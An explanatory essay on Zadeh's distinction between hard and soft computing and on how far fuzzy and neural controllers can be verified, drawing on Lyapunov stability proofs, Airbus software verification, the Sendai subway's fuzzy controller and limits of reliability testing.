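# Hard and soft computing: can learned controllers be verified?

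## What did Zadeh mean by hard and soft computing?

In the early 1990s Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and the inventor of fuzzy set theory, contrasted hard computing with soft computing, two styles of solving problems with a computer. He used "hard computing" for the conventional methods of science and engineering, which seek precision, certainty and rigour, usually from an explicit mathematical model. "Soft computing" was his term for fuzzy logic, neural networks and probabilistic reasoning, which tolerate some imprecision to make difficult problems tractable and reduce the resources needed to solve them.

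The contrast matters in control engineering, where a computer steers a physical machine and a mistake can hurt people. Control engineers have traditionally wanted a mathematical argument that the machine will work as intended, and the methods that supply one belong to hard computing. Neural networks belong to soft computing, yet engineers now propose them for aircraft, cars and medical devices. Dote and Ovaska (2001), in *Industrial Applications of Soft Computing*, date neural control of robot arms, including the space shuttle's, to the late 1980s. They also describe a proposal to fly an aircraft with two networks, one that learns an inverse model of the aircraft's dynamics in advance and another that controls the aircraft in flight.

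### Controllers and plants

The plant is the physical system to be controlled, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a heated room. The controller is the device or program that controls it. The plant's state is the set of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. For a pendulum, the two numbers are its angle and the speed of its swing.

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes a modern controller as one that senses the plant, compares its behaviour with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and acts on the plant. The command changes the plant's state, and the new state changes the next command, so controller and plant form a closed loop. Because each influences the other, ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning is unreliable, and the engineer has to analyse the two together. For example, a simple thermostat turns the heating on below the chosen temperature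 and off above it, but the heater and sensor both lag, so the room overshoots. A good thermostat turns the heater off slightly early. Feedback that ignores such dynamics can produce oscillation or runaway behaviour that the plant would not show without it. A basic requirement is therefore stability, which means that bounded disturbances should cause only bounded errors.

### A fuzzy controller and a neural one

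A fuzzy controller consists of if-then rules in everyday words, such as "if the room is cold, then the heating is high". The word "cold" stands for a fuzzy set, which things can belong to by degrees between 0 and 1. Azvine, Azarmi and Tsui, in *An Introduction to Soft Computing*, give the example of "tall", where a person of 180 cm belongs to the set to degree 0.45 and a person of 185 cm to degree 0.6. The degree measures how well the word fits a person whose height is known, so it is not a probability.

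Suppose a room at 17 °C is cold to degree 0.75 and comfortable to degree 0.25. One rule recommends full heating for a cold room and another recommends 20% for a comfortable one. In the simplest scheme, the controller weights each recommendation by its degree and applies 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20% = 80%. As the room warms, the command falls smoothly towards 20%. The classic version, which Bonissone (1997) describes in *Soft computing*, has an extra step. Each rule recommends a fuzzy set of commands, the controller merges these sets, and an operation called defuzzification reduces the result to the single number that the actuator needs. Azvine and colleagues say that complex industrial applications usually use only 10 to 20 rules.

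A neural network arrives at a command by plain arithmetic. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A popular choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Here is a complete controller with two such units. Its input e is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, and its output u is the heater's power as a fraction of the maximum:

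h₁ = ReLU(e)

h₂ = ReLU(e − 4)

u = 0.25 h₁ − 0.25 h₂

When the room is too warm, e is negative, so both units give zero and the heater stays off. When the room is up to 4 degrees too cold, only the first unit is active, and the power rises by 0.25 per degree. Beyond 4 degrees, the second unit cancels any further increase, so the power stays at 1.

These weights are easy to interpret because a person chose them. Usually, a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples or some measure of performance improves. Azvine and colleagues call this a parallel version of curve fitting. A practical network can have thousands of weights, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them.

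### Testing some cases and proving all of them

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, the heater must run at full power whenever the room is between 4 and 10 degrees too cold. A tester tries each whole number of degrees from 4 to 10, and the network gives u = 1 every time.

Now suppose that training had left three more units in the network, which subtract this amount from the output:

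4 × [ReLU(e − 5.25) − 2 ReLU(e − 5.5) + ReLU(e − 5.75)]

The bracket equals zero at every whole number of degrees, so all seven tests still pass. At 5.5 degrees, the bracket equals 0.25, the subtraction equals 1, and the heater switches off in a cold room. Tests at every tenth of a degree would expose this fault but could miss a narrower one, and each extra input multiplies the number of combinations to try. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, therefore call checks on test datasets incomplete and contrast them with the formal methods already used for hardware and automatic flight control.

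In the original two-unit network, both units are active whenever e is at least 4, so u = 0.25e − 0.25(e − 4) = 1. This one-line proof covers infinitely many inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof of this kind, showing that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Such proofs are possible for a network because it is a mathematical object, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines as a graph of operations over real numbers. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes the verification problem as a network and a property. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) adds a set of inputs, and the verifier must prove that every output from that set satisfies the property. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set, or the room's temperature over the next hour, which depends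 on the walls and the weather as well as on the network.

### Zadeh's distinction

Zadeh recalled forming the concept of soft computing in late 1990. Magdalena's *What is Soft Computing?* (2010) quotes this recollection, in which Zadeh complained that scientists commit to one methodology and proclaim it superior to all others, like someone with a hammer who sees everything as a nail. It is less certain that he also coined the phrase. Ebrahim Mamdani, who explored the first fuzzy controllers with Assilian in the 1970s, considered its origin unclear, but in *Towards soft computing* (1997) he named Zadeh as one of its greatest promoters.

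Zadeh defined hard and soft computing in 1994. In hard computing, he wrote, "the prime desiderata are precision, certainty, and rigor" (quoted by Ruspini in *Soft Computing*, 2010). Soft computing starts from the thesis that precision and certainty take resources to achieve, and that computation should exploit the tolerance for imprecision wherever possible. Rudas (1998), in *Intelligent Engineering Systems*, reports that Zadeh's hard computing included binary logic, differential equations, numerical analysis, functional analysis, mathematical programming and probability theory.

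In *Fuzzy logic, neural networks, and soft computing* (1994), Zadeh observed that people park cars easily because nobody specifies the final position exactly. If the car had to stop within a few millimetres and a fraction of a degree of a given position, the driver would need hours or days of manoeuvring and measurement. The example works only because the task tolerates imprecision, since a parked car can stand a few centimetres to the left. Zadeh made the point more generally in a New York lecture that November, published as *Fuzzy Logic* (1995). He said that even where a precise solution exists, finding it generally takes many more resources than finding an approximate one within the acceptable range.

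From this he drew a guiding principle, which was to exploit the tolerance for imprecision, uncertainty, partial truth and approximation to gain tractability, robustness, low cost and "better rapport with reality". Soft computing consisted of the methods that followed this principle. Fuzzy logic dealt with imprecision and approximate reasoning, neural networks with learning and curve fitting, and probabilistic reasoning with uncertainty. Zadeh's category of probabilistic reasoning also included genetic algorithms (which breed better solutions from a population of candidates), belief networks, chaos theory and parts of learning theory. The role model for soft computing was the human mind, according to *Soft computing and fuzzy logic* (1994).

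Zadeh had control engineering in mind from the start. *The role of fuzzy logic in modeling, identification and control* (1994) suggested that control theory might need a profound change of orientation, with soft computing replacing hard computing in the analysis and design of systems. Some of his peers had objected to this line of thought long before it was called soft computing. Rudolf Kalman, one of the founders of modern control theory, complained in 1972 of appealing slogans "unaccompanied by the discipline of hard scientific work", and Zadeh's Berkeley colleague William Kahan warned in 1975 that fuzzy theory would encourage imprecise thinking. In these remarks, both men were worried that standards of argument would slip once imprecision became respectable, but neither identified a controller that had failed.

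### Where later authors drew the line

Zadeh defined soft computing partly by a list of techniques and partly by a principle, and the two do not always pick out the same methods. Magdalena's review collects attempts at a better definition. The list is the easiest definition to apply, but it kept changing. Evolutionary computation, for example, was at first listed as a branch of probabilistic reasoning but soon became a member in its own right. In December 2008, Magdalena searched for articles with "soft computing" in the title, abstract or keywords and found 2,258. Nearly 80% of them also named fuzzy, neural, evolutionary or probabilistic methods in those fields, and about 60% of that group named more than one, so in practice the term often meant a combination of methods.

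Li, Ruan and van der Wal tried to define soft computing by an essential property instead. A process qualifies if it purposely includes imprecision in the calculation, either to describe the problem more coarsely or to relax the goal of an optimisation. This definition captures Zadeh's principle well, but it also seems to cover much everyday engineering, in which people round, simplify and stop when the answer is good enough.

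Two further definitions distinguish hard from soft computing by the kind of model used. Stephen Kercel's *Softer than soft computing* (2003) defines hard computing as the use of explicit models that engineers derive from physical principle, and soft computing as the use of implicit models that they derive from observed data. Kercel added that both run on a computer as the same kind of purely formal procedure. Bonissone separated precise models from approximate ones. He wrote that with complete and precise information about a system, formal tools such as theorem provers can label statements about its state or behaviour true or false. But real problems are typically ill-defined, and a precise model of them may be impractical, too expensive or non-existent. Engineers then have to rely on prior experience and records of inputs and outputs, and Bonissone's soft computing is the set of tools for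 working with those.

Ruspini rejected the explicit-or-implicit test. In his view, "hard" and "soft" describe the models and methods that people apply to real systems, not the systems themselves. His example was the inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep balanced upright. Engineers have its differential equations and several conventional ways to stabilise it, but fuzzy rules tuned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward signal) also work. This is awkward for Kercel's definition because the pendulum has an explicit model from physics while the fuzzy controller is learned from experience, so one closed loop contains both kinds of computing.

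Seppo Ovaska and his colleagues wrote as builders of industrial equipment. In *Fusion of soft computing and hard computing in industrial applications*, Ovaska, VanLandingham and Kamiya (2002) wrote that hard computing solutions are usually more straightforward to analyse, their behaviour and stability are more predictable, and their computational burden is low or moderate. Magdalena, by contrast, describes hard computing as the more computationally demanding of the two. They were probably thinking of different tasks. Finding an exact optimum for a complicated problem can take an enormous amount of computation, whereas a conventional control law, once derived, is often a short formula that a cheap processor can evaluate many times a second. Ovaska's group wanted to combine the two styles. In *Fusion of soft computing and hard computing*, Ovaska, Kamiya and Chen (2006) gave their main aim as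 creating intelligent hybrids that remain easy to analyse, with highly predictable behaviour and stability.

### Approximate answers and imprecise questions

In the abstract that contains the parking example, Zadeh wrote that soft computing usually seeks an approximate solution to a precisely formulated problem or, "more typically", to an imprecisely formulated one. These are two quite different situations.

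Finding the shortest route for a delivery van through fifty towns is an exact problem, since every route has a definite length. A dispatcher who accepts a route 2% longer than the best one is approximating the answer. If a program must instead pick out the photographs in which someone looks tired, the question itself is imprecise. Two careful people could disagree about a photograph, and no further measurement would show which was right.

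A parking requirement can be imprecise, like "park considerately", or precise. "All four wheels inside the painted lines, touching nothing" is precise, because any given position either satisfies it or does not, but it is also loose, because many final positions satisfy it. How much room a requirement leaves is separate from how precisely it is stated, and Zadeh's example mainly concerns how much room it leaves.

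Azvine and colleagues made almost the same division for fuzzy logic. They wrote that some applications have a vague problem, while others have a well-defined problem that does not need a precise solution, and that most applications at the time were of the second kind. This seems to conflict with Zadeh's view that soft computing "more typically" deals with vague problems. But he was describing soft computing as a whole, which includes neural networks, and Azvine and colleagues reported that these had done best on ambiguous problems that are difficult to model, such as pattern recognition.

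A learned controller may be used for a precise task with known equations, such as keeping a rod upright, or a much vaguer one, such as recognising what lies on the road ahead. In both cases, the engineer replaces a control law derived from physical principles with one produced by training, whose weights a reader cannot interpret. Can engineers still have the assurance they associate with explicit models when data determine the controller?

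## What does hard computing guarantee in a control system, and on what conditions?

An engineer with an explicit model of the plant can prove that the closed loop settles where it should, even when the model is somewhat wrong. A separate kind of proof shows that the control program meets its specification. Each proof applies to the real machine only if its conditions hold there.

### Stability by a Lyapunov function

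An equilibrium is a state in which the plant stays if nothing disturbs it. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) gives the standard definition of its stability, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any motion starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby motions also converge to it. For a marble in a frictionless bowl, the bottom is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a marble that starts near the bottom keeps rolling around it forever. With friction, the bottom is asymptotically stable because the marble gradually settles there.

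To check this definition directly, an engineer would have to solve the equations of motion for every starting state, which is rarely possible. Lyapunov's method needs only a function V of the state that behaves like energy. V must be continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else near it, and it must never increase along any motion. The engineer can check this last condition by calculating the rate of change V' from the equations of motion, without solving them. If V meets these conditions, a motion that starts where V is small can never reach states where V is large, so the equilibrium is stable. If V also strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

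Finding V is the hard part. A routine calculation gives it for linear plants, but for other plants engineers rely on physical insight, numerical search or, more recently, neural networks trained to propose a candidate.

### An upright pendulum

Consider a rod on a pivot that a motor must keep upright. Let θ be its angle from upright in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) and ω its angular speed. In units where gravity's greatest turning effect on the rod is 1, the motion obeys

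θ'' = sin θ + u

Here θ'' is the angular acceleration, sin θ is the pull of gravity away from upright, and u is the motor's push. The controller is u = −2θ − 2ω, which pushes against both the rod's lean, θ, and its angular velocity, ω.

For small angles sin θ is close to θ, which gives the linear model θ' = ω, ω' = −θ − 2ω. Try V = aθ² + 2bθω + cω². By the chain rule,

V' = −2bθ² + 2(a − 2b − c)θω + (2b − 4c)ω²

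Requiring V' = −(θ² + ω²) gives b = 0.5, c = 0.5 and a = 1.5. Textbooks write the same conditions as AᵀP + PA = −I, where A is the matrix of the linear model, P holds the coefficients a, b and c, and I is the identity matrix. The result is

V = 1.5θ² + θω + 0.5ω² = θ² + 0.5(θ + ω)²

The second form shows that V is positive except when the rod is upright and at rest. The linear model is therefore asymptotically stable from every starting state.

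The real rod follows sin θ, however, and the difference adds (θ + ω)(sin θ − θ) to V'. Write θ − sin θ as gθ, where g lies between 0 and θ²/6. The extra term is then −g(θ² + θω). Since −(θ² + θω) never exceeds (θ² + ω²)/2, it follows that

V' ≤ −(θ² + ω²)(1 − θ²/12)

So V decreases wherever θ² is below 12. The proof must also show that θ² stays below 12, since the rod could start at a small angle and swing past that limit. The second form of V shows that θ² is never larger than V, so if V starts below 12, θ² does too. For θ² to reach 12, V would first have to rise, and it cannot rise while θ² is below 12. The proof therefore holds for every starting state with V below 12. A rod released at rest has V = 1.5θ², so the proof covers releases up to 162 degrees from upright, where the rod is almost hanging down.

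Arguments of this kind easily become circular. In *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function*, Rouhling (2018) checked a published stability proof for a pendulum on a moving cart, using Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The original proof, by Lozano and colleagues, relied on V never increasing to show that the state stayed in a certain region. But V was guaranteed not to increase only if the control law was well defined, which required the state to stay in that region. The formula for the region's size was also missing a constant. Rouhling corrected both mistakes, and the theorem held.

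In that example V' depends only on the cart's speed and is zero whenever the cart stands still, so V does not strictly decrease. Lozano and colleagues therefore used LaSalle's invariance principle, an extension of Lyapunov's method. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) points out that the principle shows convergence only to a set of states, not necessarily to a single point. For the cart, that set consists of motions that lead the rod towards upright.

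Even a machine-checked proof depends on things the checker does not verify. Rouhling assumed that the pendulum's equations have unique solutions. Doll and Shames warn that their proof checker, Lean, verifies theorems but not definitions, so a slightly wrong definition of stability could make a false statement provable.

### When the model is somewhat wrong

Engineers never know a plant exactly. Robust control is the branch of control theory that proves a guarantee for every plant within a stated distance of the model. The pendulum's V already gives a result of this kind. Suppose an unknown extra push d acts on the rod, perhaps because gravity's effect is stronger than modelled or the motor is inaccurate. Suppose also that d is never larger than δ times √(θ² + ω²). It adds (θ + ω)d to V', which gives

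V' ≤ −(θ² + ω²)(1 − θ²/12 − 1.41δ)

For an error of δ = 0.3, V decreases wherever θ² is below about 6.9, and the proof covers releases at rest up to 123 degrees instead of 162. Above δ = 0.71, this V no longer gives a proof, though a different one might. The engineer needs to know how large the error can be, but not what causes it.

The small-gain theorem extends this idea to loops in which the error has dynamics of its own, such as an unmodelled vibration. The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, with the signal's size measured over its whole history. The engineer treats the modelled system as one component, with gain γ₁, and the unknown error as another, with gain γ₂. If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, the loop is stable. For example, with γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0.4, a disturbance shrinks to at most 0.8 of its original size after one trip round the loop, at most 0.64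 after two, and so on. Together with the original disturbance, these add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times its size. If γ₂ could be as large as 0.5, the product would reach 1 and the theorem would no longer guarantee stability.

Textbooks usually also assume that the loop's equations have a solution. Doll and Shames proved a version without this assumption, which bounds any signals that satisfy the equations but does not guarantee that such signals exist.

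### Proofs about the program

These theorems are about real numbers, but a control computer rounds. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives a short C program that computes x + 1 and x − 1 for a number x and prints their difference. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. It stores both results in a format whose neighbouring values near x are that far apart. Because x lies exactly halfway between two of these values, x + 1 rounds up and x − 1 rounds down.

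One way to connect the theory with the program is to express the Lyapunov function in the code. For a linear controller, the states where this function is below a given value form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. *Control software analysis, Part I Open-loop properties* (2008) uses such an ellipsoid as a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the main loop starts and after every pass. *From Design to Implementation* (2013) also generates the C code, with annotations that a proof tool can check.

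Both of these proofs concern the controller's own variables. A proof that the whole closed loop is stable also needs a model of the plant, as *Control software analysis, part II* (2008) explains. That proof can be no stronger than the original theorem, so if the engineer proved stability only near the equilibrium, inspecting the code will not extend the result to states farther away.

The best-known industrial results concern a more modest property, the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero, numerical overflow or reading beyond the end of an array. In November 2003, Astrée, a tool from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

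Astrée analyzes a program without running it. It computes an over-approximation of everything the program could do, such as a range certain to contain every value a variable can take. If the range of a divisor excludes zero, no run can divide by zero there. Astrée is sound, so it never misses an error of the kinds it covers, but it can raise false alarms when its ranges are too wide.

In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how Airbus dealt with such alarms in another control program, of about 200,000 lines. The first analysis produced 467 alarms. Astrée's developers added an option that narrowed the ranges, which left 327. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the table at issue, that difference was always greater than 1, but Astrée did not retain the information that the entries were neighbours, so it allowed for a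 difference of zero. When the engineers instructed it to treat each position in the table separately, 11 alarms remained. At least one of these was real, because the program checked two hardware registers and then read them again to divide by their sum, although their values could have changed in between. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

They also had to supply some of the premises themselves, including the range of every input and the maximum number of passes through the main loop. If a sensor delivered a value outside its stated range, the proof would no longer apply.

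A program without run-time errors can still compute the wrong command. To rule this out, Airbus engineers specify in logical notation what each C function must do, then prove that it does it. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris) reported that such proofs replaced the testing of individual functions in a critical application on the A380. The proofs do not cover the program as a whole. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) stated that no affordable technique could prove that an entire avionics program met its functional requirements. It also noted that a faulty compiler could invalidate a proof about the source code, and that the aviation software standard would always require tests on the real hardware.

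By 2018 Airbus had closed some of these gaps. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, estimated that engineers could verify about 90% of an implementation by proving individual functions, and that about 90% of those proofs were automatic once someone supplied the loop invariants. Another tool, Fluctuat, proved that rounding errors were small enough for engineers to reason as if the program used real numbers. Airbus was also introducing CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the source code. Even so, the paper described completely formal development as not quite tractable for most avionics software.

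### A motor that is too weak

The pendulum proof holds only if the motor can supply whatever push the controller commands, a condition that does not appear in its equations. At 162 degrees the controller commands a push of about 5.7. Suppose the motor can supply only 0.5 in either direction. Gravity's effect, sin θ, exceeds 0.5 at every angle between 30 and 150 degrees, so a rod at rest at 31 degrees falls away from upright even with the motor at full power. An upright rod also falls if a knock gives it a speed above about 0.51 in these units, because full power cannot stop it before it passes 30 degrees.

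The theorem is still true, but this motor does not satisfy its premise. Proving that the program computes −2θ − 2ω correctly would not change that.

No controller with limited force can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state, as Stein argued in the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have a similar effect. The published version (Stein, 2003) gives the example of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which was deliberately designed to be unstable. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations in which its actuators reached their limits. The manufacturer redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons, and only the next redesign succeeded.

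### Zadeh's objection and the control theorists' reply

Zadeh thought that such conditions made stability theory much less valuable. In a 1992 interview with the trade magazine Computer Design, *Fuzzy Logic Is Anything but Fuzzy*, he said that anyone who read the "fine print" would find the theory's guarantees much more limited than they seemed. The theorems hold if the engineer linearises the plant and makes various other assumptions, which are very hard to check. He said "you can't really sleep safely" just because a system is stable according to classical theory.

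Zadeh trusted trials more than theory. His example was the fuzzy-controlled subway in Sendai, Japan, which by his account went through some 300,000 simulations and 2,000 actual runs before it opened in July 1987. He considered its faultless service since then stronger evidence than theory. But simulations also depend on a model of the train, so they share some of the assumptions he distrusted. The actual runs avoid this problem, but there were far fewer of them. If they were independent and typical of normal service, 2,000 runs without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 670 runs. The years of service are much better evidence, but they could be collected only after the subway began carrying passengers.

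Control theorists can reply that their assumptions are at least written down, so an engineer can test them one by one. For the pendulum, the engineer can check the motor's data sheet to see whether it can supply a push of 5.7, and measure how far gravity's effect differs from the model. Robust control then limits how much harm the remaining error can do. This narrows what engineers have to judge, although they still have to decide how large the error might be.

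The difference came up at a public debate between Zadeh and the control theorist Michael Athans in 1998. *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate* (Abramovitch, 1999) reports that Athans argued it was hard to say much about a fuzzy controller's stability or performance without an explicit model. Karl Åström, one of the panellists, asked Zadeh whether he really believed in designing controllers without a model. Zadeh answered that there was a model, but a fuzzy one in the designer's head. Other people can't check the assumptions in such a model because it isn't written down.

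But people can overlook a condition even when it is in the textbooks. Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided for long. Several teams designed its controls with modern optimisation methods and discovered only at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable for its hardware. Stein complained that control engineers had come to worship abstract mathematics at the expense of its physical consequences, which is close to Zadeh's view.

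Hendrik Bode showed that, in stable systems, feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. In the 1980s Freudenberg and Looze extended this result to unstable systems, where the amplification is greater. Stein applied it to the X-29, an unstable aircraft. From its instability and the frequency at which its body began to flex, he calculated that every controller with the desired performance would amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. He also calculated the phase margin, which measures how much extra delay a control loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. The best he could find was 35 degrees, but military specifications required 45. Measurements in flight agreed closely with the calculation. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident.

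In the 1992 interview, Zadeh conceded that fuzzy control had no stability theory nearly as well developed as the classical one. He also conceded that relying on simulation instead of prediction was less desirable, though perhaps more reliable in the end.

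## What did soft computing give up, and how did fuzzy control win part of it back?

The first fuzzy controllers had no explicit plant model, which a stability proof requires. In the 1970s, Mamdani and Assilian ran a small laboratory steam engine with rules that described how a person would operate it. Their method was cheap and often worked, but trials were the only evidence that the closed loop was stable. Designers later recovered a stability theory for fuzzy control by putting a plant model back in.

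### Rules from an operator

In a Mamdani controller, a human operator supplies if-then rules like those for the heater. To keep a rod upright, the operator might suggest "if the rod leans slightly right and is swinging right, push firmly left". A handful of such rules covers the combinations of lean and swing.

Zadeh compared this procedure to translation. The engineer puts a human solution into the language of fuzzy rules, and "the translator does not take responsibility for what he or she translates", as Zadeh said in *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic* (Dr. Dobb's). The quality of the controller then depends on the operator. Michael Athans objected to this in his 1998 debate with Zadeh, which Abramovitch attended. Athans said that people are poor controllers in many situations and that control theory exists for that reason.

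The rules also leave out how the plant responds to each command. An engineer needs this to calculate whether an energy-like function V decreases, as Lyapunov's method requires. Without it, the engineer cannot tell whether the rules will balance a rod. Suppose that, near upright, the rules push back with a strength of 0.8 per radian of lean plus 1 per unit of speed. If gravity pulls the rod with a strength of 1 per radian, it exceeds the push for lean and the rod falls. If gravity pulls half as hard, the same rules bring the rod to rest upright.

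An engineer who has the plant's equations can analyse a Mamdani controller like any other nonlinear function. But engineers usually chose one because the equations were missing or too expensive to obtain. In 1992 Zadeh told Computer Design that analysis was also difficult because stability theory works best for linear systems, while fuzzy controllers are nonlinear and often control complex plants.

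### The train in Sendai

Zadeh's favourite example of a fuzzy controller that people trusted without a stability proof was the Sendai subway, though its controller was not the kind Mamdani designed. He said in Woehr's *Concluding our conversation with the father of fuzzy logic* that work on the subway began in 1979, eight years before the line opened.

*A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002), an English version of their 1983 paper, explains how fuzzy control stops a train at a platform. The brakes may deliver 30% more or less deceleration than their nominal value, the track slopes, and the speed sensor has a resolution of only 0.36 km/h. Skilled drivers cope with these conditions and can describe how. One of their rules is to leave the brake setting unchanged if the train will stop well with it.

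Mamdani's rules map the present state to a command, whereas the Hitachi engineers' rules rate the predicted result of each possible command. Ten times a second, the Hitachi program predicts where the train would stop if the brake stayed where it is or moved by one, two or three steps, and it gives each result a score between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the allowed error is 0.5 m and the train would overshoot by 2 m with the brake unchanged. "Stops well" then scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. One more step of braking would stop the train 0.3 m short, so "stops accurately" scores 0.5/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.625. The rule for the extra step also requires a comfortable ride, which scores 1 if the brake has not moved for a second and a half. A rule's score is the lowest score among its conditions, so the controller selects the extra step, which scores 0.625 against 0.25 for leaving the brake unchanged.

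The program needs a model of the train to make these predictions. Whenever the brake has stayed in one position for about two seconds, the program calculates the actual deceleration from the distance covered. Yasunobu and colleagues call this partial knowledge of the system. Zadeh's best example of fuzzy control therefore contained part of a plant model, though far less than a full set of equations.

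The published comparisons are simulations of fuzzy control against PID control, the standard conventional method, which here made the train follow a target speed curve. *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向* (大村, 秋山 and 小野関, 1986), a survey of control electronics for trains, reports that the standard deviation of the stopping error fell from 11.6 to 5.4 cm in one direction and from 10.7 to 7.1 cm in the other. Energy use fell by 2 to 3%. Togai (1990), whose company sold fuzzy technology, claimed larger gains in workshop slides, with stops three times as accurate and 10% less power.

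Yasunobu and colleagues acknowledged that PID control followed the speed curve better, but they did not consider that important, and passengers would probably agree. However, the comparison was based on comfort and stopping accuracy, and only the fuzzy controller was designed to target these directly. A conventional controller that predicted the stopping point might have done as well.

Other safeguards also protected the train against a collision if the fuzzy controller made a mistake. According to 佐藤, 大島 and colleagues (1988) in *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム*, a description of the railway's control systems, the fuzzy controller drove the train from one station to the next with automatic train control as its backup. This separate, fail-safe unit compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and brakes if necessary. A driver was also on board. A bad fuzzy command would therefore normally have caused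 a jerky ride or a misplaced stop rather than a collision. The line's safety record is evidence for the whole arrangement, and much of the credit may belong to the conventional unit.

### How much can trials show?

Even with no failures, the 2,000 actual runs that Zadeh cited would rule out only failure rates above about 0.15% per run, as calculated earlier. Togai put the number of runs at 3,000, which would lower the limit to 0.1%. But he also dated the opening to 1986, a year too early, so Zadeh's number may be more reliable.

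Rates per hour make it easier to compare the subway with other machines. If a machine fails randomly at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3. After t hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/t.

The table below applies this formula to Sendai, assuming that every run covered the whole line in 28 minutes, as in Hitachi's simulations. For the years of service, it also assumes all 19 trains ran 18 hours a day until Zadeh's interview in April 1992, which certainly overstates the hours.

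| Evidence without a failure | Hours | Failure rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 actual runs | 930 | 3 per 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 simulated runs | 140,000 | 2 per 100,000 hours |
| Service until April 1992 | 590,000 at most | 5 per million hours |
| Needed for the strictest aviation targets | 3 billion | 1 per billion hours |

The years in service are by far the best evidence in the table, since the simulations are only as good as their model of the train. That service record might well be enough for a controller backed by an independent safety system, but it is thousands of times too weak for one whose failure would kill people.

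Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about conventional software. Engineers have traditionally required life-critical systems to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, a single copy under test would take over a million years on average to fail once, and ten thousand copies tested in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

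Butler and Finelli also examined several ways to shorten the wait, including correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment with six programs, the rate fell quickly at first, in one program from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six corrections. But rarer faults take longer to find. If the trend continued, finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

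Another way is to test faster than real time, which helps when the program receives few inputs. If it receives one a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 months would be enough. But flight control software typically handles at least ten inputs a second, and so did the train controller in Sendai.

Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and use the majority result. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If not, they could fail together as often as once in a hundred hours. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together would again take too long.

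In 1992 Zadeh said that only actual use would reveal whether a program had bugs. Use reveals common bugs, but a fault that appears once in ten million hours can stay hidden for a fleet's whole life. The same problem limits what we can learn from the driving records of autonomous cars. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

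None of this shows that formal proof produces more reliable software. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no experiment could compare methods at such low failure rates, so engineers must choose between them by extrapolation or reasoning. A proof is one form of such reasoning, but its premises may be false.

### Kahan, Elkan and Athans

William Kahan repeated his criticism in March 1994, after a lecture by Zadeh in Phoenix. He said that a scientific idea must be refutable, and that fuzzy logic has no scientific content because it asserts nothing that a test could refute. The objection applies more to the rules than to the finished product. Anyone can test whether a train stops within 10 cm of its mark, but "push firmly left" is an instruction and contains no claim about the rod. If the rod falls, the designer learns that the rules need changing, but not which belief about the plant was wrong.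 Stein's calculation for the X-29, by contrast, predicted a number that engineers could compare with measurements in flight.

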